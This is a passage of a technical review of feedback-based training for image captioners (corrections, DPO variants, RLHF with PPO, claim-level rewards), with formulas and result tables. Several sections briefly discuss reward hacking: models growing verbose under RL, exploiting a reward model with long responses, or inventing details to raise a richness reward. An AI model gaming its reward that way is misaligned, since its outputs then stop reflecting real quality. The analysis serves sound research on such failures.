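During policy gradient training, the captioner samples new captions that nobody has commented on, so Ling and Fidler trained a feedback network to apply an existing comment to a new caption of the same image. The network takes the sampled caption, one of its phrases, the comment and the type of mistake, such as a wrong object or action. It classifies the phrase as correct, wrong or not relevant to the comment. If the commenter wrote that the animal is a dog and not a cat, "a cat" is wrong, "a dog" is correct, and "on a sidewalk" is not relevant.

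The training examples came from the annotations. The highlighted phrase in the original caption was labeled "wrong", its replacement "correct", and all other phrases "not relevant". The network does not receive the image, which makes its task easier but prevents it from detecting a mistake that the comment does not mention.

The reward for phrase $w_p$ in caption $c$ combines a score for the whole caption with the network's output:

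$$r(w_p)=r(c)+\lambda_f\,f(c,\text{comment},w_p)$$

Here $r(c)$ is a weighted sum of BLEU scores, $f$ is +1 for a correct phrase, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for one that is not relevant, and $\lambda_f$ sets the weight of the feedback. If "a cat sitting on a sidewalk" has a BLEU reward of 0.5, $\lambda_f=1$, and "a cat" is marked wrong, that phrase gets $0.5-1=-0.5$, while "sitting" and "on a sidewalk" keep 0.5. With a single reward for the caption, all three phrases would get 0.5.

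The feedback network had an accuracy of 74.66%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common each class was. If a caption has four phrases and one marked mistake, the other three count as "not relevant". Unless Ling and Fidler balanced the classes, a network that always predicted "not relevant" could come close to the same accuracy.

Adding the feedback raised a weighted combination of automatic scores only slightly, from 106.55 with ordinary policy gradient training to 107.67. Reviewers of *Teaching Machines to Describe Images with Natural Language Feedback* put the gain in BLEU-4 at less than half a point and questioned its statistical significance (NIPS, 2017). Part of the gain may also come from $r(c)$, because Ling and Fidler computed BLEU against the annotators' text as well as the original references. Their June 2017 preprint reports no human judgments of the final captions,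 which one reviewer asked for.

Ling and Fidler made a more informative comparison in the conference version. They trained a captioner on some of the images, then collected feedback on its captions for new ones. They report that the captioner learned more from this feedback than from human-written captions of the same new images.

### More weight on corrected words

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used corrections to reduce hallucinations, or statements that the image does not support, in multimodal language models. These models answer questions about images and can describe them at length. Annotators corrected only the hallucinated segments in about 1,400 responses from a model called Muffin. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

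Yu and colleagues chose corrections because long responses are hard to rank. One response may describe the people correctly but misread a clock, while another does the reverse, and even a clear preference does not supply the right time. They also argue that responses in a ranked pair differ in superficial wording habits and random variation as well as in the quality people want. A corrected pair keeps most of the wording the same, so the two versions should differ mainly in accuracy. They do not measure how much style differs within either kind of pair.

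Their loss is DPO with a different score for each response. Let $U$ be the positions of the unchanged words, $C$ the positions of the corrected ones, and $w_{<t}$ the words before position $t$. The score is

$$s_\theta(c\mid I)=\frac1N\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid I,w_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid I,w_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma|C|$$

The loss compares how far the score of each response has moved from its value $s_0$ under the starting model:

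$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_\theta(c^+\mid I)-s_0(c^+\mid I)\big]-\beta\big[s_\theta(c^-\mid I)-s_0(c^-\mid I)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Yu and colleagues set $\gamma=5$ and $\beta=0.5$. If an annotator changes "a cat sitting on a sidewalk" to "a dog sitting on a sidewalk", one of the six words changes, so $N=5+5\times1=10$. The changed word has a weight of 0.5 in the score and each of the others has 0.1, whereas an ordinary average would give each word 0.167. Dividing by $N$ keeps a response from gaining an advantage through its length.

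Plain DPO already concentrates on the correction to some extent. The words before the first change are the same in both responses and follow the same text, so their probabilities are equal and cancel in the subtraction. In the example, "a" cancels, which leaves "dog" against "cat" and the effect of that word on the probability of "sitting on a sidewalk". If two responses are written independently, only any opening words they happen to share cancel.

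### What the corrections achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 146 prompts, 50 asking for image descriptions and 96 asking questions. Human annotators marked every hallucinated segment. The table gives the percentage of responses with each type of error. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a collection of short questions about images with human answers, before using the corrections.

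| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before further training | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with extra weight | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract of *RLHF-V* is the relative reduction in object errors only. The relative reduction across all types of hallucination is 26%. Of the 146 responses, 109 contained a hallucination at the start, 95 after training on VQAv2, and 81 after training on the corrections. The human answers to short questions in VQAv2 therefore account for half of the overall improvement, although the reduction in object errors came entirely from the corrections.

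The test is too small to show that the extra weight helps. Hallucinations appeared in 84 responses with plain DPO and 81 with the weighted loss, and each hallucination rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. Plain DPO made fewer errors with numbers.

Corrections appear to be an efficient form of feedback. Yu and colleagues found that 200 of their own corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 human rankings from another project. However, differences in the source and quality of the responses may explain part of this gap in efficiency. The corrections were also made to the output of Muffin, the model being trained, and DPO works best on pairs that come from that model.

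The procedure does little about omission, because annotators corrected hallucinations but were not told to add what a response left out. Ling and Fidler's more general form let annotators report missing content, but they asked for deletions in 841 cases and additions in only 334. A captioner trained on such data could make fewer errors partly by saying less. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4, RLHF-V scored 75.3 for detailed description, compared with Muffin's 79.7, while its conversation score rose to 93.1 from Muffin's 89.3. Each category has only 30 questions, so the lower description score is weak evidence of a loss of detail.

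### Learning the author's style

Training on text by a more capable author can even increase hallucination. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on about 1,200 long descriptions from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model then mentioned many more objects, but the share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. Longer responses have more room for errors, which may explain part of the rise. Yu and colleagues also suggest that the model learned to give details it could not perceive. Corrections carry less of this risk because they keep most of what the model wrote.

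That experiment used imitation, but DPO has a related weakness when the preferred and rejected captions have different authors. Suppose the preferred caption is shorter in 80% of pairs. A captioner could make short captions more probable for every image until its probabilities implied an 80% preference for the shorter one. Its average DPO loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.50 without using the image. If the preferred caption were always shorter, the loss could approach zero.

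In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO uses the image. They trained Bunny, a multimodal model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions with GPT-4 as judge, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

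This is strong evidence that DPO gained little from the images in this dataset. The two models may still have learned different things, since they could answer different questions correctly and reach the same score. Silkie's responses come from 12 models, so many pairs probably contain responses from two different models, which would make them easier to rank by wording.

### Preferring the right image

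Wang and colleagues added a comparison in which only the image changes. For a preferred caption $c^+$, its image $I$ and a damaged version of that image $I'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{image}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c^+\mid I)}{p_0(c^+\mid I)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c^+\mid I')}{p_0(c^+\mid I')}\right)\right]$$

To reduce this loss, the model has to make the caption more probable with the right image than with the damaged one, relative to the starting model. It cannot do this by favouring a style, because the caption is the same in both cases.

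The loss does not follow exactly from the DPO derivation. In ordinary DPO, the two captions share an image, so $\beta\log Z(I)$ cancels. With two images, $\beta\log Z(I)-\beta\log Z(I')$ remains, and the loss omits it. The loss is better seen as a practical way to train the model to use the image, without DPO's theoretical guarantee.

Wang and colleagues got the best results when $I'$ was a random crop that apparently kept less than 20% of the image. When $I'$ was an unrelated photograph, 40.7% of image descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 27.0% for the crop. They suggest that a model can recognise an unrelated image too easily to learn much from it. Yu and colleagues had excluded random cropping from their training because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions, and training on that mismatch teaches the model to hallucinate. Wang and colleagues use the same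 mismatch as a negative example.

Their other addition is an anchor, which discourages the model from making the preferred caption less probable:

$$L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c^+\mid I)}{p_0(c^+\mid I)}-\delta\right)\right]$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta=0$. The anchor gives different losses to two outcomes that DPO treats as equal. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$, the DPO loss was 0.456 whether the dog caption's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.03 or fell to 0.01. The anchor loss is 0.60 for the rise and 0.88 for the fall.

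mDPO adds both terms to the DPO loss with equal weight. The table gives the results for Bunny. The last column is the percentage of image descriptions that mention an absent object.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | Answers with a hallucination (%) | Descriptions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
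| DPO with image pairs | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

The image pairs help more than the anchor, and the combination helps most. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from questions that contain a false assumption about the image, one of the benchmark's eight question types. DPO scored 1.50 on these questions, and mDPO scored 4.17. A model that relies on the wording of a question will tend to answer as if the assumption were true, so this gain suggests that mDPO made Bunny use the image more.

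Experts who compared answers from the mDPO and DPO models rated mDPO's as better or equal in 89% of cases and DPO's as better in the other 11%. The 89% includes ties, so it does not show how often they preferred mDPO.

mDPO also increased omission in Bunny. On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,000 images with labelled objects, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 58.9% after DPO to 37.7% after mDPO. The share of the labelled objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues call this decrease minor. For a caption meant to describe an image in full, it is a real cost. With LLaVA-1.5, a larger model, coverage was 51.8% before preference training and 52.4% after mDPO, so the cost is not inevitable.

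Later papers describe the problem as unsolved. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that comparing responses cannot guarantee that a model interprets the image accurately. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that even with preferences over images, multimodal DPO remains prone to overfitting, especially when the data are imbalanced. In *PEA-DPO* (2026), Wu, Wang and He find that models often fail to distinguish an image from a version without its critical content. They propose another loss that uses preferences over images.

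### Alt text from social media

Alt text is a short description of an online image that a screen reader can speak aloud. In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write alt text from an image and the text of its post. They first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6, a multimodal model with seven billion parameters, on about 202,000 alt texts that Twitter and Pinterest users had written for their own images, then trained it further on about 18,000 preference pairs.

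The preferred text in each pair is the user's, with grammar corrected by Google's Gemini model. Gemini also wrote the rejected text. Fu and colleagues gave it the post and the user's alt text, and asked what suboptimal alt text it would write. Gemini then compared the two texts in both orders. If it did not choose the user's text both times, it wrote a new rejected text, with up to three attempts. Fu and colleagues also filtered the rejected texts by hand to make sure they were clearly worse. The user's text is therefore preferred by design, and the pairs do not record a reader's choice between two independent captions.

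Because Gemini wrote every rejected text, the model could learn a style shortcut. Fu and colleagues argue that a bias specific to Gemini has limited effect because preference learning relies on relative ranking. But a relative loss does not remove a consistent difference in style between the preferred and rejected texts, and the model can reduce the loss by learning that difference. Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment without images would show how much of the gain depends on style.

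*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) avoids the problem in a different task, training a model to read text from images. The same model writes one response from the original text and another from a picture of that text, and the response to the original text is the preferred one. DiCO also compares captions from a single model. Neither method can use the extra knowledge a human writer brings.

MCM-DPO compares the correct combination of image, post and alt text with combinations in which one or more parts are wrong. With three parts, there are seven ways to do this, and each has its own DPO loss:

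| What is wrong in the rejected combination | Weight of the loss |
|---|---|
| Alt text | 1.0 |
| Image | 0.5 |
| Post | 0.5 |
| Image and alt text | 0.2 |
| Post and alt text | 0.2 |
| Image and post | 0.2 |
| Image, post and alt text | 0.2 |

The wrong post comes from another example, and the wrong image is the original with added noise. The model can't use style as a shortcut in the losses that change only the image or post, because the alt text is the same on both sides. However, the four comparisons that include Gemini's text account for 1.6 of the total weight of 2.8.

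The main tests compare the model's output with alt text that users wrote. The table also includes mDPO, which Fu and colleagues trained on the same pairs.

| Training | CIDEr, Pinterest | METEOR, Pinterest | CIDEr, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on user texts | 99.3 | 41.1 | 144.6 |
| Then DPO | 157.7 | 40.8 | 146.3 |
| Then mDPO | 183.9 | 41.4 | 153.2 |
| Then MCM-DPO | 208.0 | 40.6 | 158.7 |

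MCM-DPO's gain over DPO is large on Pinterest and modest on Twitter, and mDPO achieves about half of that gain on both. On Pinterest, CIDEr more than doubles but METEOR hardly changes. METEOR gives more weight to covering the words of the reference, so preference training may have removed surplus words without capturing more of what users mentioned. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a collage about Washington, the MCM-DPO text is about half as long as the DPO text.

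Learning to be brief is useful here, since alt text should be concise. But any resemblance to the way users write raises these scores, so they can't be used to tell whether style or accuracy has improved.

The ablations do not settle the matter. Removing the loss in which all three parts are wrong lowered CIDEr on Pinterest from 208.0 to 165.2, more than removing either of the other groups of losses. Trained on that loss alone, the model reached 193.7, well above DPO. This is surprising if the benefit comes from isolating the image, as in mDPO, because that loss changes all three parts at once. The post also matters, since CIDEr was 194.7 without the losses that change two parts and fell to 163.5 when the loss for a wrong post was also removed. The 194.7 is uncertain, however, because all four scores in that row match those in another table for a model trained with unrelated images, and one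 of the rows may be a misprint.

Fu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a rejected image generally works better when it resembles the original. Rotation keeps all of an image's content but gave the lowest CIDEr of the five methods they tried (191.4), probably because the caption still fits the rotated image. Completely black images gave 200.4. The best result came from a fairly high level of noise, and the highest level they tried did better than the lowest.

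People also preferred MCM-DPO to DPO, choosing its text in 39% of comparisons and DPO's in 10%. These preferences are better evidence of quality than word overlap, but the comparison did not include the model before preference training, so it does not show how much DPO on the user and Gemini pairs improved the captions.

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from a separate test, in which Fu and colleagues applied MCM-DPO to LLaVA-1.6 using the correction data from RLHF-V. The two responses in each pair share most of their wording, and there is no post. On AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 38.9% with DPO and to 27.9% with MCM-DPO. Object coverage stayed at about 61%, so the model did not reduce its errors by mentioning fewer of the labelled objects.

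## Reward models trained on comparisons of long captions

Comparing two captions takes less work than correcting one, but it provides less information, and this gap widens as captions get longer. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) found in *A Glance Is All You Need* that a sample of COCO captions averaged 10 words, while the human descriptions in ImageInWords, a collection of very detailed captions, averaged 171. Machine-written captions of about that length contained an average of 29 separate statements, 22 true and 7 false. Someone comparing two such captions has to reduce almost 60 statements to one choice.

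Suppose a short caption of a street makes 10 statements, 9 of them correct, and a long caption makes 30, 24 of them correct. The short caption is more accurate (90% against 80%) and contains one error instead of six, but the long caption gives the reader 15 more correct details, though it may also be tedious to read. Someone has to decide how much weight to give accuracy, coverage, length and style, and a reward model trained on the resulting choices has to infer those weights.

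### Human comparisons in LLaVA-RLHF

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, made most of this decision with a rule for annotators. Their model, LLaVA-RLHF, is a general vision-language assistant that answers questions about pictures and describes them, so only part of its training and testing concerns captions.

They first fine-tuned the assistant by imitation, then sampled new responses from it for 10,000 conversations about images. Crowdworkers compared the responses in pairs, at a cost of $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison. They were told to choose the response with fewer hallucinations, and to choose the more helpful one only if they saw a tie. The short caption of the street wins under this rule, with one error against six. Because the rule compares the number of errors rather than the error rate, a caption that makes three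 times as many statements at the same error rate should lose.

One of the examples for annotators compares two descriptions of a crowded street. The first mentions an Apple store and vehicles that are not there, and the second mentions an umbrella that nobody is holding. The second wins because it has fewer hallucinations. The stored pair records only that the second won, not why, so the reward model needs many other pairs to learn that the vehicles counted against the first description and that the "lively" atmosphere, which both mention, did not.

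Another example contradicts itself. Its label marks the first of two responses about a sleeping cat as having fewer hallucinations, but according to its explanation, the first response misplaces the cat's paws and the second is factual. This may be a misprint in the paper. If the crowdworkers saw the example in this form, it undermined the main rule they had to apply.

The reward model has the same architecture as the assistant, except that it outputs a single score for the whole response. Sun and colleagues trained it with the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss, which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's.

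### How PPO uses the scores

Sun and colleagues then trained the assistant to raise this score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for reinforcement learning in general. The ordinary policy gradient uses each batch of sampled captions for one update and then discards it. Sampling long captions from a large model is slow, so PPO makes several updates with the same batch. After the first of these, the captions come from a slightly older model, $p_{\text{old}}$, and each word needs an importance weight:

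$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(w_t\mid I,w_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(w_t\mid I,w_{<t})}$$

PPO maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The function "clip" replaces any weight outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. The advantage $A_t$ corresponds to the reward minus the baseline. With Sun and colleagues' settings, it is the reward still to come after word $t$ minus the prediction of another network, the value model, at that point. SCST uses one baseline for the whole caption, whereas the value model's prediction changes from word to word, although the reward model still scores only the finished response.

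Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and the model gave the word "umbrella" a probability of 0.10 when it sampled the caption. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so there is no gradient to raise the probability further. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. When an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so later updates can still correct it.

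Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Their method averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 without any limit. Clipping restrains only the updates from one batch, so the assistant could still move far from its starting point over the roughly 500 batches that Sun and colleagues used. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. With this penalty, PPO needs four networks: the model in training, its frozen starting version, the reward model and the value model.

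### Human captions as facts for the reward model

In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the assistant's new responses, and so did not penalise them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poor image understanding of the model they initialised it from, which had been trained in the same way as the assistant.

Factually Augmented RLHF gives the reward model extra text about the image. For COCO photographs, this text is the five human reference captions. The reward model receives the captions both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores new responses, but the assistant never receives them. The captions make it easier for the reward model to detect an invented object that clearly conflicts with them.

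Five ten-word captions contain much less detail than a paragraph-long caption, which limits their use for checking it. They can help identify a mention of a dog that isn't in the image, but they rarely include enough detail to verify the text on a distant sign. The reward model might even learn to penalize correct details because none of the short captions mention them.

The assistant also tended to become more verbose during reinforcement learning, although the annotators' rule favoured fewer errors. One possible cause is that longer responses looked more helpful when annotators judged two responses equal on hallucination. Length is also much easier for a reward model to detect than a false statement. Sun and colleagues countered this with a penalty proportional to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). For detailed descriptions, the penalty was 40 times the response's length divided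 by the maximum length of 896, so another 100 tokens lowered the reward by 4.5 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 4.5 points corresponds to a 99% chance of being preferred. The penalty for general questions was a quarter as large. The length of LLaVA-RLHF's descriptions therefore depends heavily on the penalty its developers chose, as well as on human preferences.

### Better descriptions, but not fewer hallucinations

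Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the assistant on two benchmarks. The detailed-description score comes from LLaVA-Bench and is relative to GPT-4's own answers. The last column covers all 96 questions in MMHal-Bench, 12 of which ask for a description of the whole image.

| Model | Detailed description (LLaVA-Bench) | Whole-image description (MMHal-Bench, 0–6) | Answers with a hallucination |
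|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, imitation only | 74.6 | 1.17 | 67% |
| 7 billion, with RLHF | 79.0 | 1.75 | 68% |
| 13 billion, imitation only | 75.5 | 1.50 | 55% |
| 13 billion, with RLHF | 82.5 | 2.25 | 57% |

Description scores rose at both model sizes, but the share of answers containing a hallucination did not fall. MMHal-Bench also gives points for informative answers, so a model can improve its score without making fewer errors. Description scores rose less than complex reasoning scores, where the smaller model went from 95.0 to 109.5 on LLaVA-Bench.

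The experiments also leave the value of the extra captions uncertain. With the smaller assistant and the larger reward model, ordinary RLHF scored 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench and 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, while the factually augmented version scored 94.1 and 2.1. Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker MMHal-Bench result to long responses that exploited the ordinary reward model. But they describe the length penalty as part of the augmented method, so the two versions may have differed in both the captions and the penalty. Enlarging the reward model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the LLaVA-Bench score of ordinary RLHF by more, from 87.8 to 93.4.

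Human checks by Yu and colleagues gave more favourable results on hallucination. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's responses, compared with 80.8% for the original LLaVA. In an automatic test of detailed descriptions, the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 63.0% to 38.1%. These differences include the effect of the extra imitation data that Sun and colleagues used before RLHF, so they can't be attributed entirely to training on human preferences.

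The two groups disagree about LLaVA-RLHF's detailed descriptions and about GPT-4's reliability as a grader. Yu and colleagues give the model a detailed-description score of 74.3, no better than the original LLaVA's, although their other LLaVA-Bench scores for it are close to those of Sun and colleagues. They also found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text it received about each image was incomplete. Sun and colleagues had reported 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people on two models' responses.

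### Splitting a caption into statements

Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later work. In *CapRL++*, a captioner trained on the scores of a general-purpose learned judge became worse at describing images, which is a further reason to doubt a single overall score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* had already tried separate, weighted reward models for written answers to questions. People preferred the resulting answers to those of ordinary RLHF in 30.5% of cases and judged them worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

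*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from richness in image captions and replaces the annotators with automatic checks. To compute its evaluation score, DCScore, a language model first splits the caption into the smallest statements that make sense by themselves, such as "the car is red". GPT-4o then matches these with the statements in a detailed human caption and checks each one against the image.

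Let $P$ be the set of statements in the caption, $P_{\text{true}}$ the correct ones, $O$ the statements in the human caption, and $Q$ the matches between the two captions. Precision and recall are

$$s_p=\frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|},\qquad s_r=\frac{|Q|+|P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}{|O|+|P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}$$

The term $P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q$ contains correct statements that the human caption lacks. These details don't raise a caption's CIDEr score, but DCScore adds them to both the numerator and denominator of recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. DCScore is the average of two F1 scores, one for all statements and one that excludes inferences and comments, leaving only statements that directly describe the image.

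For the two captions of the street, suppose the human caption contains 25 statements, all matches are correct, and every statement directly describes the image.

| Caption | Statements | Correct | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Long | 30 | 24 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Long, with 10 trivial true statements added | 40 | 34 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

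DCScore gives the long caption the higher score, but annotators following the rule in LLaVA-RLHF would reject it. The last row shows that statements such as "the road has a surface" raise both precision and recall, even though most readers would prefer the caption without them.

DCScore matches human ratings of long captions much better than earlier scores do. On 500 captions from various models, its correlation with the ratings was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The best earlier score reached 0.42, CLIP-Score 0.22 and CIDEr 0.05. DCScore's correlation fell to 0.55 with short COCO-style captions as references, but was 0.65 with detailed captions by GPT-4o, almost as high as with human-written ones. Ye and colleagues give the number of annotators only as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder, so the reliability of the ratings is hard to assess.

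They also ranked 13 models by DCScore and by more than 1,000 human votes on pairs of descriptions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. But ranking models of very different quality is easier than choosing between two captions from the same model, which a reward has to do during training.

### Two reward models in FeedQuill

FeedQuill, the training method in the same paper, splits captions into statements as DCScore does, but needs no human captions. It samples several captions for an image, and several open vision-language models classify each statement as correct or incorrect. The accuracy score $c_p$ is the fraction of a caption's statements judged correct, and the richness score $c_r$ is the number of statements.

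Each score produces its own set of preference pairs. The short caption of the street wins on accuracy, and the long one wins on richness. Ye and colleagues train a separate reward model on each set with the same pairwise loss as in LLaVA-RLHF. PPO then maximises a weighted sum of the two models' scores,

$$r(c,I)=r_{\text{accuracy}}(c,I)+0.5\,r_{\text{richness}}(c,I)$$

with a KL coefficient of 0.05. If the short caption leads by 0.8 on accuracy and the long caption leads by 2.0 on richness, the long caption wins by 0.2. With a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the short caption would win by 0.2.

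The weight of 0.5 does not mean that richness matters half as much as accuracy, because the two reward models' scores can be spread differently. The pairwise loss trains each model to rank captions, and the distance between its scores depends partly on how predictable the ranking is. Length is easy to detect and closely tied to the number of statements, so the richness model can lower its loss by spreading its scores widely. Accuracy is harder to predict, which tends to keep the accuracy model's scores closer together. A developer therefore has to tune the weight by looking at the resulting captions.

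Ye and colleagues tested each reward model alone on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The chat score comes from LLaVA-Bench.

| Reward | Chat, 7 billion | DCScore, 7 billion | Chat, 13 billion | DCScore, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.3 | 24.50 | 72.8 | 25.55 |
| Accuracy only | 67.3 | 25.21 | 74.3 | 26.23 |
| Richness only | 46.2 | 10.03 | 56.9 | 15.11 |
| Both | 76.0 | 34.52 | 78.3 | 37.73 |

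Training with only the accuracy reward raised DCScore by just 0.7 points at each model size, and training with only the richness reward cut the smaller model's score by more than half. A captioner can satisfy the accuracy reward by making a few safe statements, and the richness reward by inventing details. When both rewards are used, adding a statement increases the combined reward only if the gain in richness exceeds the loss in accuracy.

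DCScore favors FeedQuill because both measure the same two qualities in almost the same way. Results on other tests also improved. On CHAIR, which checks captions for objects that aren't in the image, the smaller model's rate fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. The 40.5% reduction in hallucination reported in the paper's introduction corresponds to a benchmark score rising from 1.85 to 2.60, not to 40.5% fewer hallucinations.

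The strongest FeedQuill model scored 55.65 on DCScore, above GPT-4o's 53.44, even though GPT-4o did the checking. FeedQuill's advantage did not extend to WildVision, a benchmark of real-world questions that covers much more than captions and is designed to reflect human preferences. FeedQuill scored 59.6 there, and GPT-4o scored 89.4.

The source of the training captions also affected the results. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, reward models trained only on pairs of its own captions gave a DCScore of 26.32, pairs from other models gave 34.84, and a mixture of the two gave 37.73. DPO works best with pairs from the model being trained, but a reward model has to score the captioner's output as the captioner changes, so it benefits from training on more varied captions.

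### What human and automatic judgments cost and miss

| | LLaVA-RLHF | FeedQuill |
|---|---|---|
| Source of judgment | Crowdworkers | Several vision-language models |
| Training pairs | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Main cost | $3,000 for annotation | Computing to split and check captions |
| Balance of accuracy and detail | Fewer hallucinations first, with a length penalty | Two rewards, with a chosen weight |

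At 30 cents each, 200,000 human comparisons would cost $60,000. FeedQuill avoids this cost by using models to check captions, though a caption with 30 statements and three checking models requires 90 yes-or-no answers. Using models also lets a developer produce more pairs whenever the captioner changes. In FeedQuill's tests, performance kept improving as the number of pairs grew from 5,000 to 200,000.

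Crowdworkers can recognise a serious error that every available model misses, but their judgment reaches the captioner only through a reward model that itself perceives images poorly. A single choice between long captions also gives the reward model little information about where the error is. Yu and colleagues found the human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF much less efficient than their own corrections.

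FeedQuill locates errors more precisely, but its checkers can make the same mistakes as the captioner. Some of the checkers are from the LLaVA family, as are all the captioners it trained. On held-out pairs from Yu and colleagues, where people had corrected hallucinations, FeedQuill's reward model picked the corrected response 71.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This tests the reward more directly than DCScore's correlation with human ratings does, because the reward uses different checkers from DCScore and no human captions.

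Counting statements also gives them all equal weight. For someone who cannot see the image, a mistake about a traffic light matters far more than a mistake about a shade of grey, yet each lowers $c_p$ by the same amount. The richness score counts false statements too, and only the accuracy reward discourages them.

Neither of FeedQuill's rewards measures whether a caption reads well. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a captioner with rewards for accuracy, coverage and language quality, using a judge model to score captions during training. When they removed the language reward, DCScore rose from 52.0 to 53.4 and the captions became nearly twice as long. But the score on CapArena, a benchmark that compares captions in pairs, fell from −12 to −51, below the untrained model's −34. The language reward also enforced the limits on length, so excessive length may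 have contributed as much to the drop as poor style.

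## Scoring a long caption claim by claim

FeedQuill checks a caption's statements one at a time, but only to build preference pairs for its reward models. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does the checking during the captioner's training. For each caption the captioner produces, a judge model lists how it differs from a second caption of the same image, checks each difference against the image, and records the errors in both captions. A formula then turns the list into a reward, counting hallucinations and omissions separately so that a developer can set the penalty for each.

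### Listing the differences

The judge is Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a Google model that accepts images. Gemini also wrote the second caption, whereas reference captions usually come from people. For each difference, the judge names the aspect, such as the colour of an awning, and gives one of four verdicts: the new caption is right, Gemini's caption is right, both are wrong, or the image supports both. It gives each error a short label, such as "count mismatch", and a severity of 3 for false statements, 2 for missing or incomplete facts, or 1 for faults of style or tone.

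Under the prompt, the judge also counts "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows red. According to the paper, repetition counts as an error too, but the published prompt has no such rule.

The judge uses Gemini's caption only to decide what to check. If the new caption mentions a bicycle that Gemini's caption leaves out, the judge checks the image for the bicycle. A false statement that appears in both captions is not penalized, because it produces no difference to check. Such shared mistakes are likely here because the captioner, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, was first trained to imitate Gemini's captions of two million images.

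### From a list of errors to a reward

Let $D$ be the number of differences. $E_c$ is the total severity weight of the errors in the new caption, and $E_s$ is the total for Gemini's caption. The default weights are 1 for level 1, 1.25 for level 2 and 1.6 for level 3, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest of them. The two alternative rewards are

$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{E_c-E_s}{w_{\max}D},\qquad R_{\text{actor-only}}=1-\frac{E_c}{w_{\max}D}$$

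The paper calls the captioner the "actor." The relative reward is 0.5 when the two captions are equally good and rises when Gemini's caption has more errors. The actor-only reward does not count Gemini's errors, although Gemini's caption still affects which differences the judge finds.

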